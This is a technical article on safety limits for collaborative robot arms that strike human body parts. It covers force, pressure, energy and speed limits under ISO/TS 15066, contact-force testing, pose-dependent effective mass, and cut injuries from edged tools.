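At 1.35 m/s, the 15 kg arm carries 13.6 J. After it hits a free hand, the two reach a common speed of about 1.29 m/s, and 13.1 J of the energy is still motion. The tissue stores only 0.52 J. An engineer could call either figure the energy limit for the hand:

- Transferred energy: ½μv² must not exceed F_max²/2k, which is 0.52 J.
- Carried energy: ½m_R v² must not exceed (1 + m_R/m_H) × F_max²/2k, which is 13.6 J.

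Both limits give the same speed for a free hand. When the hand is trapped, all the carried energy goes into the tissue, so both limits are 0.52 J.

Mixing them up can make a robot needlessly slow. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) proposes a controller that keeps the arm's whole kinetic energy below F_max²/(2k). The controller was meant to avoid the conservative assumptions behind the speed formula, but in the hand example it would permit only 0.26 m/s, because it allows the arm to carry no more energy than the tissue can store. Zanella and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming that the body part is trapped in every collision.

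The opposite mistake is dangerous. If someone calculates an energy limit of 13.6 J for a free hand and the robot then pins the hand to a bench, the tissue has to absorb 26 times the energy that corresponds to the force limit.

The speed limit for a free hand also does little to restrict the robot's mass. As the robot gets heavier, μ approaches the mass of the hand, and the permitted speed levels off at 1.32 m/s. A machine with an effective mass of 1,000 kg could move at that speed, carrying about 870 J, and the calculated force would still be 280 N. The formula covers only the first compression of the tissue. Zanella and colleagues warn that the remaining energy can drive further motion after the impact, and a hand that starts free can become trapped partway through.

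The distinction between transferred energy and the arm's kinetic energy also matters when an engineer borrows a threshold from injury research. Some of the studies that Zanella and colleagues review measured how much energy skull or neck tissue absorbed before it failed. Such a threshold is comparable to the transferred energy, and to the arm's kinetic energy only if the body part is trapped.

Padding is also fairly simple to account for in terms of transferred energy, since a soft cover stores some of the energy that would otherwise go into the hand. Svarny and colleagues add ½k_s d² to the allowed energy, where k_s is the pad's stiffness and d is the distance it can compress. For a pad of 3 N/mm that can compress by 16 mm, this adds 0.38 J. The permitted speed for a trapped hand rises from 0.26 to 0.35 m/s under the limit for brief contact, and from 0.13 to 0.26 m/s under the limit for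 sustained contact. The calculation assumes that the pad compresses fully, which a hard spot over its electronics might prevent.

### Does the collision have to be inelastic?

The formula in the 2016 specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not bounce apart. Benzi and colleagues object that most real collisions are partly elastic, and that the speed limit is therefore often too strict.

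Zanella and colleagues show that it is unnecessary to assume the collision is inelastic. The force peaks when the arm and hand reach the same speed, which happens before any rebound. By then, the same energy has gone into the spring whether or not they later bounce apart. The derivation above reaches the standard's formula without assuming an inelastic collision. A bouncier collision therefore does not justify a higher speed.

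This argument holds for a pure spring. If the tissue also resists being compressed quickly, the force depends on the speed of compression as well as its depth, and may peak earlier.

*A design metric for safety assessment of industrial robot design* (Vemula, Matthias and Ahmad, 2018) compares collision models with a small set of impacts on living tissue. The five impacts come from an earlier experiment by Behrens and Elkmann, in which a pendulum of 4.16 or 8.65 kg struck one volunteer's fastened arm at 0.64 to 0.94 m/s. The best match was a nearly elastic model, in which the bodies separate at 90 percent of their approach speed.

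The simple formula for a trapped body part does reasonably well on the same impacts. With the standard's stiffness of 40 N/mm for the lower arm and 30 N/mm for the upper arm, it compares with the measurements as follows:

| Place struck | Pendulum mass (kg) | Speed (m/s) | Calculated peak (N) | Measured peak (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower arm | 8.65 | 0.64 | 376 | 351 |
| Lower arm | 8.65 | 0.74 | 435 | 447 |
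| Upper arm | 8.65 | 0.83 | 423 | 393 |
| Upper arm | 8.65 | 0.94 | 479 | 523 |
| Upper arm | 4.16 | 0.83 | 293 | 212 |

Four of the five calculated forces are within 9 percent of the measured ones, which is good for such a crude model. But two of the calculated forces are too low, and a formula meant to bound the force should never underestimate it. The measurements also come from only one person's arm, so they cannot show how much the error varies between people.

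### Tissue that stiffens and hands that brace

The stiffness of real tissue changes as it is compressed. DGUV's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022) draws on curves of force against compression measured at 24 points on the body, and describes each curve with two slopes. DGUV calculates the permitted energy as the area under the curve between the force at which the robot detects the collision and the maximum force.

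Suppose, using invented values, that the tissue of the hand has a stiffness of 40 N/mm up to 70 N and 100 N/mm above that. At 280 N it would store 0.43 J instead of 0.52 J, and the permitted speed for a trapped hand would fall from 0.26 to 0.24 m/s. With other stiffness values, the permitted speed could rise instead.

The mass of the body part is less certain, because it depends on posture. Zanella and colleagues explain that the standard's values partly allow for this. A typical man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but the standard uses 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. The thigh weighs about 9.8 kg, but the standard uses 75 kg, the whole body's weight, because a standing person's leg cannot recoil freely.

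There is no such allowance for the hand when someone stiffens their wrist or leans on a straight arm. If bracing raised the hand's effective mass to 2 kg, the same blow at 1.35 m/s would produce about 490 N instead of 280 N. An engineer looking for places where the hand could be clamped would probably miss this case, because the hand would not be trapped.

The robot's mass is also uncertain. Svarny and colleagues treat the UR10e as 15 kg, but Kirschner and colleagues get 10.9 kg by applying the same rule to the manufacturer's figures for the joints. That difference alone raises the speed limit for a trapped hand from 0.26 to 0.31 m/s. The true effective mass also changes with the arm's pose and can be higher or lower than the standard's estimate.

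The model omits other effects entirely. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) note in *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines* that it covers a single, straight-on impact at one point and ignores friction, sideways loads, repeated impacts and changes in the contact area as the tissue deforms.

### Contact area and the pressure limit

The formula turns a pressure limit into a speed in the same way. If the pressure is even, the force is the pressure p times the contact area A, so

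v_max = A p_max / √(μk).

For the back of the non-dominant hand, the pressure limit for brief contact is 380 N/cm². A tool that touches 0.4 cm² of skin reaches that limit at 152 N, which lowers the permitted speed from 1.35 to 0.73 m/s for a hand that is free to move. Uneven pressure would lower that speed further.

Zanella and colleagues conclude that doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 cm² allows twice the speed. They reason that the standard's force limits assume a contact of 1 cm² or less, and that engineers can raise them for larger contacts. This advice is risky because Behrens and Pliske treat maximum force as a separate limit. On the back of the hand, that limit already applies at 1 cm² if the pressure is even, so a larger contact area is no reason to raise it to 560 N.

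### Permitted speeds across the body

The hand is an extreme case because it is light and stiff. The table applies the formula to the same 15 kg robot arm hitting other parts of the body, using the values in Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi.

| Body region | Sustained force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Free, brief limit (m/s) | Trapped, sustained limit (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
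| Back and shoulders | 210 | 35 | 40 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 10 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 150 | 30 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 40 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.21 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.35 | 0.13 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 50 | 75 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 60 | 75 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Of these regions, the hand has the highest speed limit when it is free to move and the lowest when it is trapped. This is a problem because the hand is the part of the body people usually put between a robot and a workbench, where it can be trapped.

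Any error in the force limits also causes an error in the speed limits calculated from them. The permitted speed is proportional to the force limit, and the permitted energy to its square. If an engineer replaces the standard's 420 N limit for a brief blow to the shoulder joint with Fraunhofer's 100 N, the permitted speed for a free shoulder falls from 0.68 to 0.16 m/s, and the permitted energy falls to about a seventeenth.

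Zanella and colleagues made a similar comparison for a lighter arm, the Franka Emika Panda, whose effective mass is 5.5 kg by the standard's estimate. They calculated the speed limit for each body region in many poses and directions of movement. Their reference case assumed a free body part, the brief limit and a robot mass calculated for each pose. Assuming a trapped body part and the sustained limit instead cut the average speed limit to 49 percent of the reference for the back and 26 percent for the hand. When they also used the standard's estimate of the robot's mass, the average fell to 27 percent for the back and 14 percent for the hand.

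These percentages are sound, but the paper's speeds for the hand are too high. With the standard's robot mass, they are about 2.0 m/s, which corresponds to a force of 400 N, whereas the formula gives 1.39 m/s for 280 N.

A robot loses the most speed when it cannot detect which part of the body it might hit, because it then has to stay within the limit for the face, which is the lowest. For the Panda, that means 0.15 m/s if the head can recoil and 0.10 m/s if it cannot, compared with an average of 1.77 m/s for a blow to a back that is free to move in the reference case. Zanella and colleagues see this as a reason to develop robots that track people and recognise where clamping could occur.

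With such tracking, a robot could move more than ten times faster, but the higher speed would be justified only if the tracking were correct. An AI controller may bring the arm close to a bench, a wall or its own base in ways nobody planned. Unless something reliably rules out trapping in all those places, the engineer has to start from the speed limit for a trapped body part.

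## Measuring contact forces on the real robot

The speed formula leaves out the robot's motors, its reaction to a collision and most of the effect of its pose. An engineer therefore has to drive the real robot into a device that simulates the body part and compare the measured force and pressure with the limits. This works well for a robot that repeats one path, but deciding where to measure is much harder when an AI controller can put the arm in any pose.

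### How a contact test works

The current test method is in ISO/PAS 5672, *Robotics* (2023). According to Fraunhofer IFF's *New ISO Standard for Testing the Forces of Cobot Collisions*, the earlier national rules left many points open and partly contradicted each other. The drafting group used results from COVR, a European research project that had published step-by-step test protocols. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (measurement of peak pressure)* (2021) covers a robot that traps a body part against something solid.

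The measuring device has a plate that slides on guides and compresses a spring. A sensor behind the spring records the force over time. A rubber pad covers the plate, and a thin film on the pad records the pressure. The tester chooses the spring and pad to match the stiffness of the body part being simulated. The tester then bolts the device to a frame at least 20 times stiffer than the stiffest spring, because a more flexible frame would absorb some of the impact.

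The robot has to run as it will at work, with its final program, tools, workpieces and safety settings. The tester warms it up for an hour and switches off any protective measure that is not safety-rated. The tester then places the measuring device at the contact point, square to the direction of movement, and backs the arm up along its path so that it reaches its programmed speed before it hits the device. Each test takes three runs.

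The highest force in the first half-second must stay within the limit for brief contact, and the highest force after that must stay within the limit for sustained contact. The pressure film records only one peak for the whole contact, so that peak must stay within both pressure limits. In an invented example, a robot presses on a device set up for the back of the hand. The force peaks at 271 N and settles at 95 N, and the film shows 300 N/cm². Both forces are within their limits of 280 N for brief contact and 140 N for sustained contact. The pressure is within the limit of 380 N/cm² for brief contact but exceeds the limit of 190 N/cm² for sustained contact, so the robot fails.

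A fixed measuring device represents a trapped body part. For a body part that can recoil, ISO/PAS 5672 offers a device with a moveable measuring unit, or a fixed device whose readings the tester converts. In their 2022 study of soft skins, Svarny and colleagues mounted the device on drawer slides, with a total moving mass of 5.3 kg. By the two-mass formula, a 15 kg arm hits this rig with 2.6 times the force it would exert on a free 0.6 kg hand, so the rig is a strict test for a hand alone. A soft skin lowered the impact forces on this rig by about 40 percent.

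None of these tests includes the person's speed. *Testing Methods for Power & Force Limited Collaborative Applications* (2018), an earlier American guide from the Robotic Industries Association, leaves out forces due to human motion. If a worker might reach towards the arm, the engineer has to add the speed of the hand to the test speed. ISO/PAS 5672 also excludes friction, shearing and falls.

The choice of test points depends largely on judgement. Testers following COVR take them from the risk assessment and look for the point on the path where the robot is most likely to crush someone. Each combination of tool, workpiece, safety setting and body part is a separate test. ISO/PAS 5672 does not specify how to find the hazardous contacts. The Danish Technological Institute's *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots* describes a commercial service in which a specialist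 and the customer pick the most critical points together.

### How closely the device imitates the body

If the measuring device is softer than the body part, its readings are too low, because peak force rises with the square root of stiffness. The stiffness values in ISO's 2016 specification came from the same literature survey as the provisional force limits, and nobody had verified them in experiments. In *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) calculated new stiffness values from Fraunhofer's pendulum tests on volunteers. They warn that combining the new force limits with the old stiffness values would give incorrect results and could endanger workers' health.

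The comparison excludes the slow pinching tests, because tissue is stiffer when compressed quickly. In the impact tests, the tissue usually gave way easily at first and then stiffened. The table compares the slope of the stiffer part with the standard's single value.

| Body point | Standard's stiffness (N/mm) | New value (N/mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Abdominal muscle | 10 | 1.7 |
| Thigh muscle | 50 | 12.3 |
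| Shoulder joint | 35 | 18.4 |
| Forearm muscle | 40 | 20.9 |
| Back of the hand | 75 | 48.0 |
| Middle of the shin | 60 | 143.5 |

At most of these points, the old values make the device too stiff, so it overstates the force. At the shin, they make it too soft. By the formula, a device set to 60 N/mm would show about 35 percent less force than the shin receives, but the shin value is less certain than most because the leg probably shifted a little during the tests.

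The new values are also partly estimates. The measurements were made with a small, hard probe, but the force limits came from a wider foam pad, so Behrens and Zimmermann scaled up the curves to reach those limits. For the forearm muscle, they multiplied the force at every depth by 1.44.

Even with the right values, building a device that matches them is difficult. Pressure films wrinkle on soft padding and show false peaks, so the pad has to be hard rubber, which cannot reproduce the soft first stage of compression. The device is therefore slightly strict, because it absorbs less energy than the body would. The rubber also makes the device as a whole softer than its spring. Behrens and Zimmermann measured only 73.9 N/mm for a device with the stiffest of the five springs they considered, which was rated at 150 N/mm.

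They intended no body part to be more than 25 percent stiffer than the device that represents it. By their own figures, the shin and forehead exceed this limit, with the forehead's stiffness at 232.6 N/mm. According to the formula, the device would show 28 percent too little force for the shin and 44 percent too little for the forehead. A broader contact would stiffen the device's rubber, but its spring would still keep the overall stiffness below 150 N/mm. DGUV's *Development and evaluation of a metrological concept for collaborative robots* also reports that springs and rubber imitate some body regions poorly. Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence for bony places than for soft ones.

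### Why the same speed gives different forces

Unlike the standard's estimate, a robot's actual effective mass depends on its pose and on the direction of contact. The usual formula, which goes back to the roboticist Oussama Khatib, is

m_u = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u).

Here u is a vector of length 1 in the direction of contact. M is the arm's inertia matrix, which relates joint torques to joint accelerations, and J is the Jacobian, which converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. Both M and J change with the arm's pose.

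The denominator is easiest to read from right to left. A push of 1 N in direction u puts a torque on each joint (Jᵀu). These torques accelerate the joints (M⁻¹), and the joints accelerate the contact point (J). The leftmost uᵀ gives the part of that acceleration in the direction of the push. Since mass is force divided by acceleration, the formula gives the mass someone would feel when pushing the arm at that point in that direction.

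For example, a uniform 12 kg rod hinged at one end has an effective mass of 4 kg when pushed sideways at its free end. Halfway along, where the push has less leverage, the effective mass is 16 kg, more than the mass of the whole rod. A push on the free end straight towards the hinge cannot turn the rod, so the effective mass is infinite. A robot arm stretched out straight comes close to this last case. ISO's 2016 specification advises against any contact in such poses, according to Kirschner and colleagues.

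### Force maps of two arms

Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured how much a robot's pose affects collision force. They drove two collaborative arms, the UR10e and the KUKA LBR iiwa, straight down onto a fixed measuring device set up for the back of the hand. They made 934 measurements at different heights, distances from the robot's base, and speeds between 0.20 and 0.40 m/s. At the same speed, the force varied by more than 100 percent across the workspace and was highest low down and close to the base.

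They then fitted a formula to the results for each arm. For the UR10e at 0.20 m/s, it gives these forces at the corners of the area they tested:

| Height above the base | 0.52 m from the base | 0.89 m from the base |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 m | 200 N | 142 N |
| 0.14 m | 398 N | 184 N |

The standard's formula for a trapped hand gives 212 N everywhere, which is about 50 percent too high in the far upper corner and 47 percent too low in the near lower corner. An engineer who measured only in the far upper corner would conclude that the standard was conservative, but the same arm at the same speed exceeds the 280 N limit nearer its base.

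Svarny and colleagues needed only 27 combinations of position and speed to fit each map. When they checked the maps against all their measurements, the largest underestimate was 3.7 percent for the UR10e and 9.3 percent for the KUKA. They suggest adding 10 percent to the predicted force, which covers both errors.

The maps apply only to downward impacts with the last joint of these arms, and the researchers do not expect them to hold for other directions or other parts of the arm. A simple model of a three-joint arm showed a similar pattern of effective mass, but the researchers leave open whether effective mass explains all the variation. The robots' controllers probably react fast enough to change even the first peak. On the KUKA, for example, a stricter collision-detection setting lowered the forces by about 5 percent on average.

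After the first peak, the UR10e bounced back, so the contact was brief even though the device could not move. The KUKA stayed in contact and oscillated. Svarny and colleagues conclude that the 280 N limit could apply to the UR10e, while the KUKA would have to meet the 140 N limit.

### Conflicting definitions and four robots

Whether a bounce like this counts as brief contact depends on which definitions in the 2016 specification are used. The opening definitions are based only on whether the body part can recoil, so under them the bounce is sustained contact. Kirschner and colleagues point out that a later pair of definitions also includes how long the force lasts. If a robot hits a trapped hand and immediately backs away, the contact fits neither of the later definitions.

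A guide from the testing company TÜV Austria treats any contact of up to half a second as brief if the person can pull away afterwards. COVR's test similarly applies the higher limit to the first half-second, even though the device represents a trapped body part.

Kirschner and colleagues' trials with four commercial robots show how much the choice matters. They calculated speeds for a free hand as well as the trapped-hand speeds for the 280 N limit. They measured the force in the middle of the test area and 10 to 20 cm further out.

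| Robot | Speed, hand treated as free (m/s) | Speed, hand treated as trapped (m/s) | Peak force at trapped-hand speed, middle (N) | Peak force at trapped-hand speed, further out (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR10e | 1.25 | 0.28 | 316 | 230 |
| Franka Emika | 1.29 | 0.40 | 289 | 228 |
| KUKA LBR iiwa 14 | 1.27 | 0.36 | 368 | 279 |
| Techman TM5-700 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 427 | 292 |

Three of the four robots exceeded the limit in the middle position but met it further out, so whether they pass would depend on where the tester put the device. The formula's real error is somewhat larger than it appears in the table, because the speeds are about 8 percent lower than the formula gives for the robot masses in the paper. For the Techman in the middle position, the measured force is about 1.65 times the force the formula gives at 0.28 m/s.

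Correcting the effective mass but not the rest of the model can make the robot more dangerous. For the Franka Emika, the pose-dependent formula gave 2.9 kg instead of the standard's 5.5 kg, which raised the permitted speed to 0.55 m/s. At that speed, the measured force was 413 N in the middle and 347 N further out. The standard's overestimate of this arm's mass had partly compensated for the model leaving out the motors and reaction time.

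For the back, the standard's formula was mostly too strict. Even at the speeds calculated for a free body part, only the KUKA (444 N) and the Techman (443 N) exceeded the 420 N limit, both in the middle position. Kirschner and colleagues recommend replacing the formula with measured force maps for short blows to trapped body parts.

### Estimating the force while the robot moves

Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024, revised 2026), in *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, put the pose-dependent formula into the control loop of a UR10e robot. The robot has a skin that senses which part of the arm has touched something. The program estimates the collision force from that part's speed and effective mass, and the robot stops only if the estimate is above the limit. In a mock packing task at 0.6 m/s, the average time was about 8 seconds, compared with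 14.5 seconds when the robot stopped at every touch.

To check the estimates, the researchers measured 60 impacts on a fixed device at 0.4 m/s. The average peak force was 98 N, with a standard deviation of 44 N. They had put foam on the device to keep the robot's safety system from interrupting the test, and they calculate that without the foam the average would have been 117 N, with a standard deviation of 53 N. The program's estimate was 175 N. Because this is higher than the measured average, they describe the method as conservative.

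An average cannot show that an upper bound holds, because the bound has to hold for every impact. If the corrected forces were roughly normally distributed, about one impact in seven would exceed the 175 N estimate, and about one in three would exceed the 140 N limit. Some of the variation in force came from impacts slightly off centre and from differences in when the robot stopped, but real collisions vary in these ways too. Rustler and colleagues say that their experiments show the method is feasible, not that it is ready for use.

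The method also requires knowing the payload and where a body part could be trapped, and an engineer may not have this information. It assumes that the arm pushes in the direction it moves. But if a wedge-shaped cover sweeps past someone, it pushes them partly sideways, and the effective mass in that direction may be much higher. Rustler and colleagues suggest calculating the force for directions all around the contact point and using the highest.

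### From one path to every pose

Under COVR's rules, a passed test covers only the program that was tested. The engineer should lock the program after the test, because any change to it requires a new validation. Revalidation is already a burden for ordinary robots. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 52 minutes to find a safe speed for one contact point and one body part. With three points and two body parts, revalidating after a small change to the workplace would take more than five hours. They conclude that this makes flexible workplaces uneconomical.

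An AI controller that works out a new movement each time has no fixed path to validate. The tests and models therefore have to cover every pose and direction the safety controller permits, and every part of the arm that could hit someone. They must also include the heaviest payload and the sharpest edge the robot could present, because the contact area changes with the tool and the pose, as Zanella and colleagues note.

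Measurement alone cannot cover every pose of a robot arm. Suppose the arm has six joints and turning the base does not change the force, as Svarny and colleagues confirmed for the UR10e to within 10 N. Only ten positions for each of the other five joints would give 100,000 poses. At 52 minutes per pose, testing them all for one direction and one body part would take about ten years without a break.

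A model alone is not enough either, as the results for the Franka Emika show. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) argues that the standard's half-mass method gives no formal guarantee for all collaborative robots. The practical solution is to use a model to find the worst cases and measurements to correct it:

1. List the poses, speeds and payloads that the safety controller allows, and leave out only what it reliably prevents.
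2. Calculate the effective mass and force across all of them, in every direction of contact.
3. Measure at the poses with the highest calculated forces, and at some others in case the model has ranked them wrongly.
4. Increase all the calculated forces by the largest underestimate found, with a further margin for poses nobody measured.
5. Set the speed so that even the highest corrected force stays within the limit.

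This gives strong evidence but not proof, since the model may still be wrong between the measured poses. However, it does not depend on guessing which poses the AI controller will prefer. COVR already applies the same reasoning to speed. If a robot has no safety function that limits collision energy, the tester must run it at maximum speed, even if the job never requires that speed.

Staying within the 280 N force limit slows the robot. According to the fitted formula for the UR10e, the arm could move down at 0.40 m/s in the far upper corner of the tested area without exceeding the limit. In the near lower corner, it produces 398 N at 0.20 m/s, so it would have to slow to 0.14 m/s if force is proportional to speed. With a single speed limit for the whole area, the arm would take about 7 seconds to travel a metre, instead of 2.5 seconds at 0.40 m/s. The standard's formula allows 0.26 m/s,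 which is too fast near the base and slower than necessary further out.

Even 0.14 m/s may be too fast, because the force was highest at the edge of the tested area and was still rising towards the base and the table. An AI controller that can move the arm closer to either could therefore probably exceed the limit.

The engineer can recover some speed by keeping the arm out of the poses that produce the highest forces. If the safety controller kept the UR10e at least 0.70 m from its base, the highest force in the rest of the tested area would be about 280 N at 0.20 m/s. The speed limit could therefore rise by about 40 percent, although the arm could no longer work near its base. A limit that varied with the pose would save more time, but the safety controller would need reliable pose and payload data and would have to slow the arm before it reached a worse pose.

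## Testing the limits together instead of one at a time

An engineer may measure carefully and still test each limit only by itself. For example, the arm may pass at its highest speed with a light load, and at a low speed with its heaviest load. An AI controller may then swing the heaviest load at the highest speed, and a safety controller that checks each quantity only against its own limit will allow it. Nobody can test every combination, but if two conditions hold, a single combination is the worst, and testing it is enough.

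### The worst permitted combination

Suppose the harm from a contact depends only on a few quantities, such as mass and speed, and each of them has a ceiling. Suppose also that harm never falls when one quantity rises and the others stay the same. The worst permitted case is then the one in which every quantity is at its ceiling at once. If the quantities are q₁ to qₙ and their ceilings are L₁ to Lₙ,

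harm(q₁, …, qₙ) ≤ harm(L₁, …, Lₙ) whenever every qᵢ ≤ Lᵢ.

The proof starts with any combination the limits permit. Raising one quantity to its ceiling while leaving the others alone never reduces harm. Raising each quantity in turn therefore leads to a combination, with all of them at their ceilings, that is at least as harmful as the first. Since the first could have been any permitted combination, none is more harmful than the one with every quantity at its ceiling.

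A robot that reaches all its limits at once is still within each one, so the limits allow this combination. They therefore bound harm at a level H if and only if this case causes no more than H. The only exception is a robot that physically cannot reach all its limits together, perhaps because its motors are too weak to move the heaviest load at top speed. The engineer can then test the worst combination the arm can reach.

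This result is useful for a robot with an AI controller because the engineer does not have to predict which combinations the controller will choose. Testing every combination of ten values for each of four quantities would take 10,000 tests, and the result replaces them with one. The result applies only to a single contact, so it does not cover harm that depends on the order of events.

### A mass limit and a speed limit

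For a hand trapped against a bench, the standard gives a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a limit of 140 N for sustained contact. An engineer might cap the robot's effective mass at 20 kg and its speed at 0.2 m/s. In the simple model without motors, the peak force is v√(mk), where v is the speed, m is the effective mass and k is the stiffness. The table gives this force for some of the permitted combinations of mass and speed.

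| Effective mass | 0.1 m/s | 0.15 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 61 N | 92 N | 122 N |
| 10 kg | 87 N | 130 N | 173 N |
| 20 kg | 122 N | 184 N | 245 N |

An engineer who starts from 5 kg at 0.1 m/s gets 122 N by raising only the speed to its ceiling of 0.2 m/s, or only the mass to its ceiling of 20 kg. Both tests pass, but raising the speed and mass together gives 245 N, which is 75 percent over the force limit.

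The reason is the arm's energy. The hand's tissue can store 0.13 J before the force reaches 140 N. The arm carries 0.1 J in both passing tests, but 0.4 J when both quantities are at their ceilings.

For masses between 5 and 20 kg, about a quarter of the permitted combinations of mass and speed exceed 140 N, so the unsafe combinations are not confined to one extreme. The same problem occurs at higher speeds if an engineer uses the 280 N limit for brief contact, as some experts would for an arm that backs away at once. If every speed in the example doubles, the two separate tests each give 245 N and pass, but the combination gives 490 N.

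Adding more quantities widens the gap. Suppose the motors may also push with up to 50 N during the collision. Starting again from 5 kg at 0.1 m/s, adding only this push raises the peak force from 61 to 129 N by the formula that includes the motors, so a third test passes. With mass, speed and push all at their limits, the peak force is 300 N.

### Missing limits and limits in the wrong direction

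The result fails if harm also depends on a quantity that has no limit, such as the arm's pose, which is easy to overlook. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009), in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, found that even a light arm can seriously endanger someone it clamps when the arm is nearly straight, because it can then exert very large forces. Suppose an arm has two links, each 0.5 m long, and its elbow motor exerts a torque of 50 newton-metres. When each link is 30 degrees off the line from the shoulder to the gripper, the arm pushes along that line with 200 N. When each is 5 degrees off, it pushes with about 1,150 N. A limit on motor torque therefore bounds the force only if the engineer also limits the pose.

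The result also fails if harm rises as a quantity falls. That quantity needs a floor instead of a ceiling, and the worst combination then has it at its floor and the others at their ceilings. The proof is the same, except that it lowers this quantity instead of raising it.

A few quantities are most dangerous in the middle of their range. For example, a joint may be harmless at both ends of its travel but straighten the arm somewhere in between. Testing only at the limits would miss this, so the engineer has to search the whole range, as with the force maps.

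Other quantities belong to the person, and no limit on the robot restricts them. The engineer has to assume their worst values in the situations covered. For an ordinary blow, the list looks like this:

| Quantity | Harm is worse when it is | What the engineer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Effective mass | Higher | Set a ceiling on the load and restrict the pose |
| Speed of the arm | Higher | Set a ceiling |
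| Push of the motors | Higher | Set a ceiling |
| Contact area | Lower | Set a floor, through the design of the arm, tool and workpiece |
| Distance the padding can compress | Lower | Set a floor |
| Tissue stiffness | Higher | Assume the stiffest tissue for each part of the body |
| Mass of the body part | Higher | Assume the body part is trapped, unless something prevents it |
| Speed of the person towards the arm | Higher | Assume the fastest approach covered |

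Going through such a list is probably the most valuable part of the exercise, because we cannot detect a missing quantity from the mathematics.

### Contact area and pressure

Contact area is the most important quantity to set a minimum for. Suppose a robot presses on the back of someone's hand with a steady 140 N, the force limit. Through a surface the size of the Mainz probe, about 2 cm², the average pressure is 71 N/cm². Through 0.5 cm² it is 280 N/cm², and through 0.1 cm² it is 1,400 N/cm². The last two exceed the standard's limit of 190 N/cm² for sustained pressure there, but a test of the force limit would give the same result in all three cases.

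A pressure limit without a force limit has the opposite problem, because it allows too much force when the contact area is large. In an example, BGIA (2009), the German institute that drew up the early limits for collaborative robots, assumes a pressure limit of 50 N/cm² for the hand and fingers. On 10 cm² of skin, that limit alone would allow 500 N, far above the 135 N force limit that BGIA assumes.

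BGIA suggests dividing the force limit by the pressure limit to get a rough minimum contact area, which the worst-combination test needs. For the back of the hand, this gives 0.74 cm², the area above which a contact with even pressure reaches the force limit before the pressure limit. Real pressure has peaks, so the minimum should be larger. At the finger pad in the Mainz study, the median peak pressure was about six times the average pressure implied by the median force. If the same ratio applied to the back of the hand, the minimum would be about 4.6 cm².

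Setting a minimum for a dimension other than area may not limit pressure enough. BGIA required opposite edges of a contact surface to be at least 5 mm apart. A round knob 5 mm across meets this rule but has an area of only 0.2 cm². At BGIA's 135 N limit for squeezing a hand, it would exert almost 690 N/cm², more than eleven times BGIA's pressure limit of 60 N/cm². BGIA also required installers to test that the pressure was within the limit, and the knob would fail that test.

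The standards deal with sharp objects by banning them. BGIA ruled out sharp, pointed, shearing and cutting edges and rough surfaces wherever a collision was possible. The trade site Machinebuilding.net, in *ISO/TS 15066, Robots and robotic devices*, quotes a similar rule from the 2016 specification, which names needles, shears and knives as examples.

This works for a robot with one fixed tool, since an engineer can inspect the tool. It works less well for an AI controller that chooses what to pick up and how to hold it, since turning the gripper can point a corner forward without changing anything the safety controller checks. The minimum contact area then has to be guaranteed another way, such as with a guard around the gripper or a restriction on the objects within the robot's reach.

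### Cuts from edges and corners

Nearly all the research behind the limits used blunt objects. Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, list 13 earlier studies of pain and injury, none of which used an edged object. They therefore struck pig feet with a 90-degree metal wedge, a pointed 90-degree metal corner and the edge of a metal sheet 1.5 mm thick.

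The experiment used two pendulums. One carried the metal object and stood in for the robot, with an effective mass of about 3 to 9 kg and a speed of 0.25 to 2 m/s. The other carried the pig foot and could swing away, like a hand that is free to recoil. The small side claws represented fingers, and the middle of the foot represented the back of the hand. The researchers ran 720 impacts and looked for imprints, cuts and damage to tendon or bone. The body part's effective mass was 2.6 kg in half the impacts and 6.4 kg in the other half.

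The table shows the percentage of impacts that cut the skin. Each column covers every robot mass and all speeds up to the one given.

| Object | Body part | Up to 0.5 m/s | Up to 1 m/s | Up to 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 2.6 kg | 0 | 0 | 19.8 |
| Wedge | 6.4 kg | 0 | 8.3 | 31.8 |
| Corner | 2.6 kg | 0 | 25.0 | 54.2 |
| Corner | 6.4 kg | 16.7 | 31.7 | 62.7 |
| Edge of sheet | 2.6 kg | 0 | 6.3 | 40.6 |
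| Edge of sheet | 6.4 kg | 0 | 6.3 | 39.6 |

Nineteen impacts damaged tendon or bone, all at speeds above 1 m/s. Some dented the bone, but none broke it into pieces.

Kirschner and colleagues conclude that cuts are unlikely below 0.5 m/s when the hand is free. That is a fair statement about risk, but a 0.5 m/s limit does not guarantee that harm stays below the level of a cut, because the corner cut the heavier body part in one impact in six at or below that speed. Even where no cuts occurred, the true cut rate could be about 6 percent, because each of those results comes from at most 48 impacts if the impacts were spread evenly.

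Force did not predict the cuts well either. With the heavier body part, the average force in impacts that cut the skin was 514 N for the wedge (standard deviation 89 N) and 448 N for the corner (standard deviation 246 N). Most of the wedge's cuts therefore came well above the standard's 280 N limit for a brief blow to the hand, but 280 N was well within the usual range for cuts from the corner. A force limit that prevents most cuts from one object may allow many from another.

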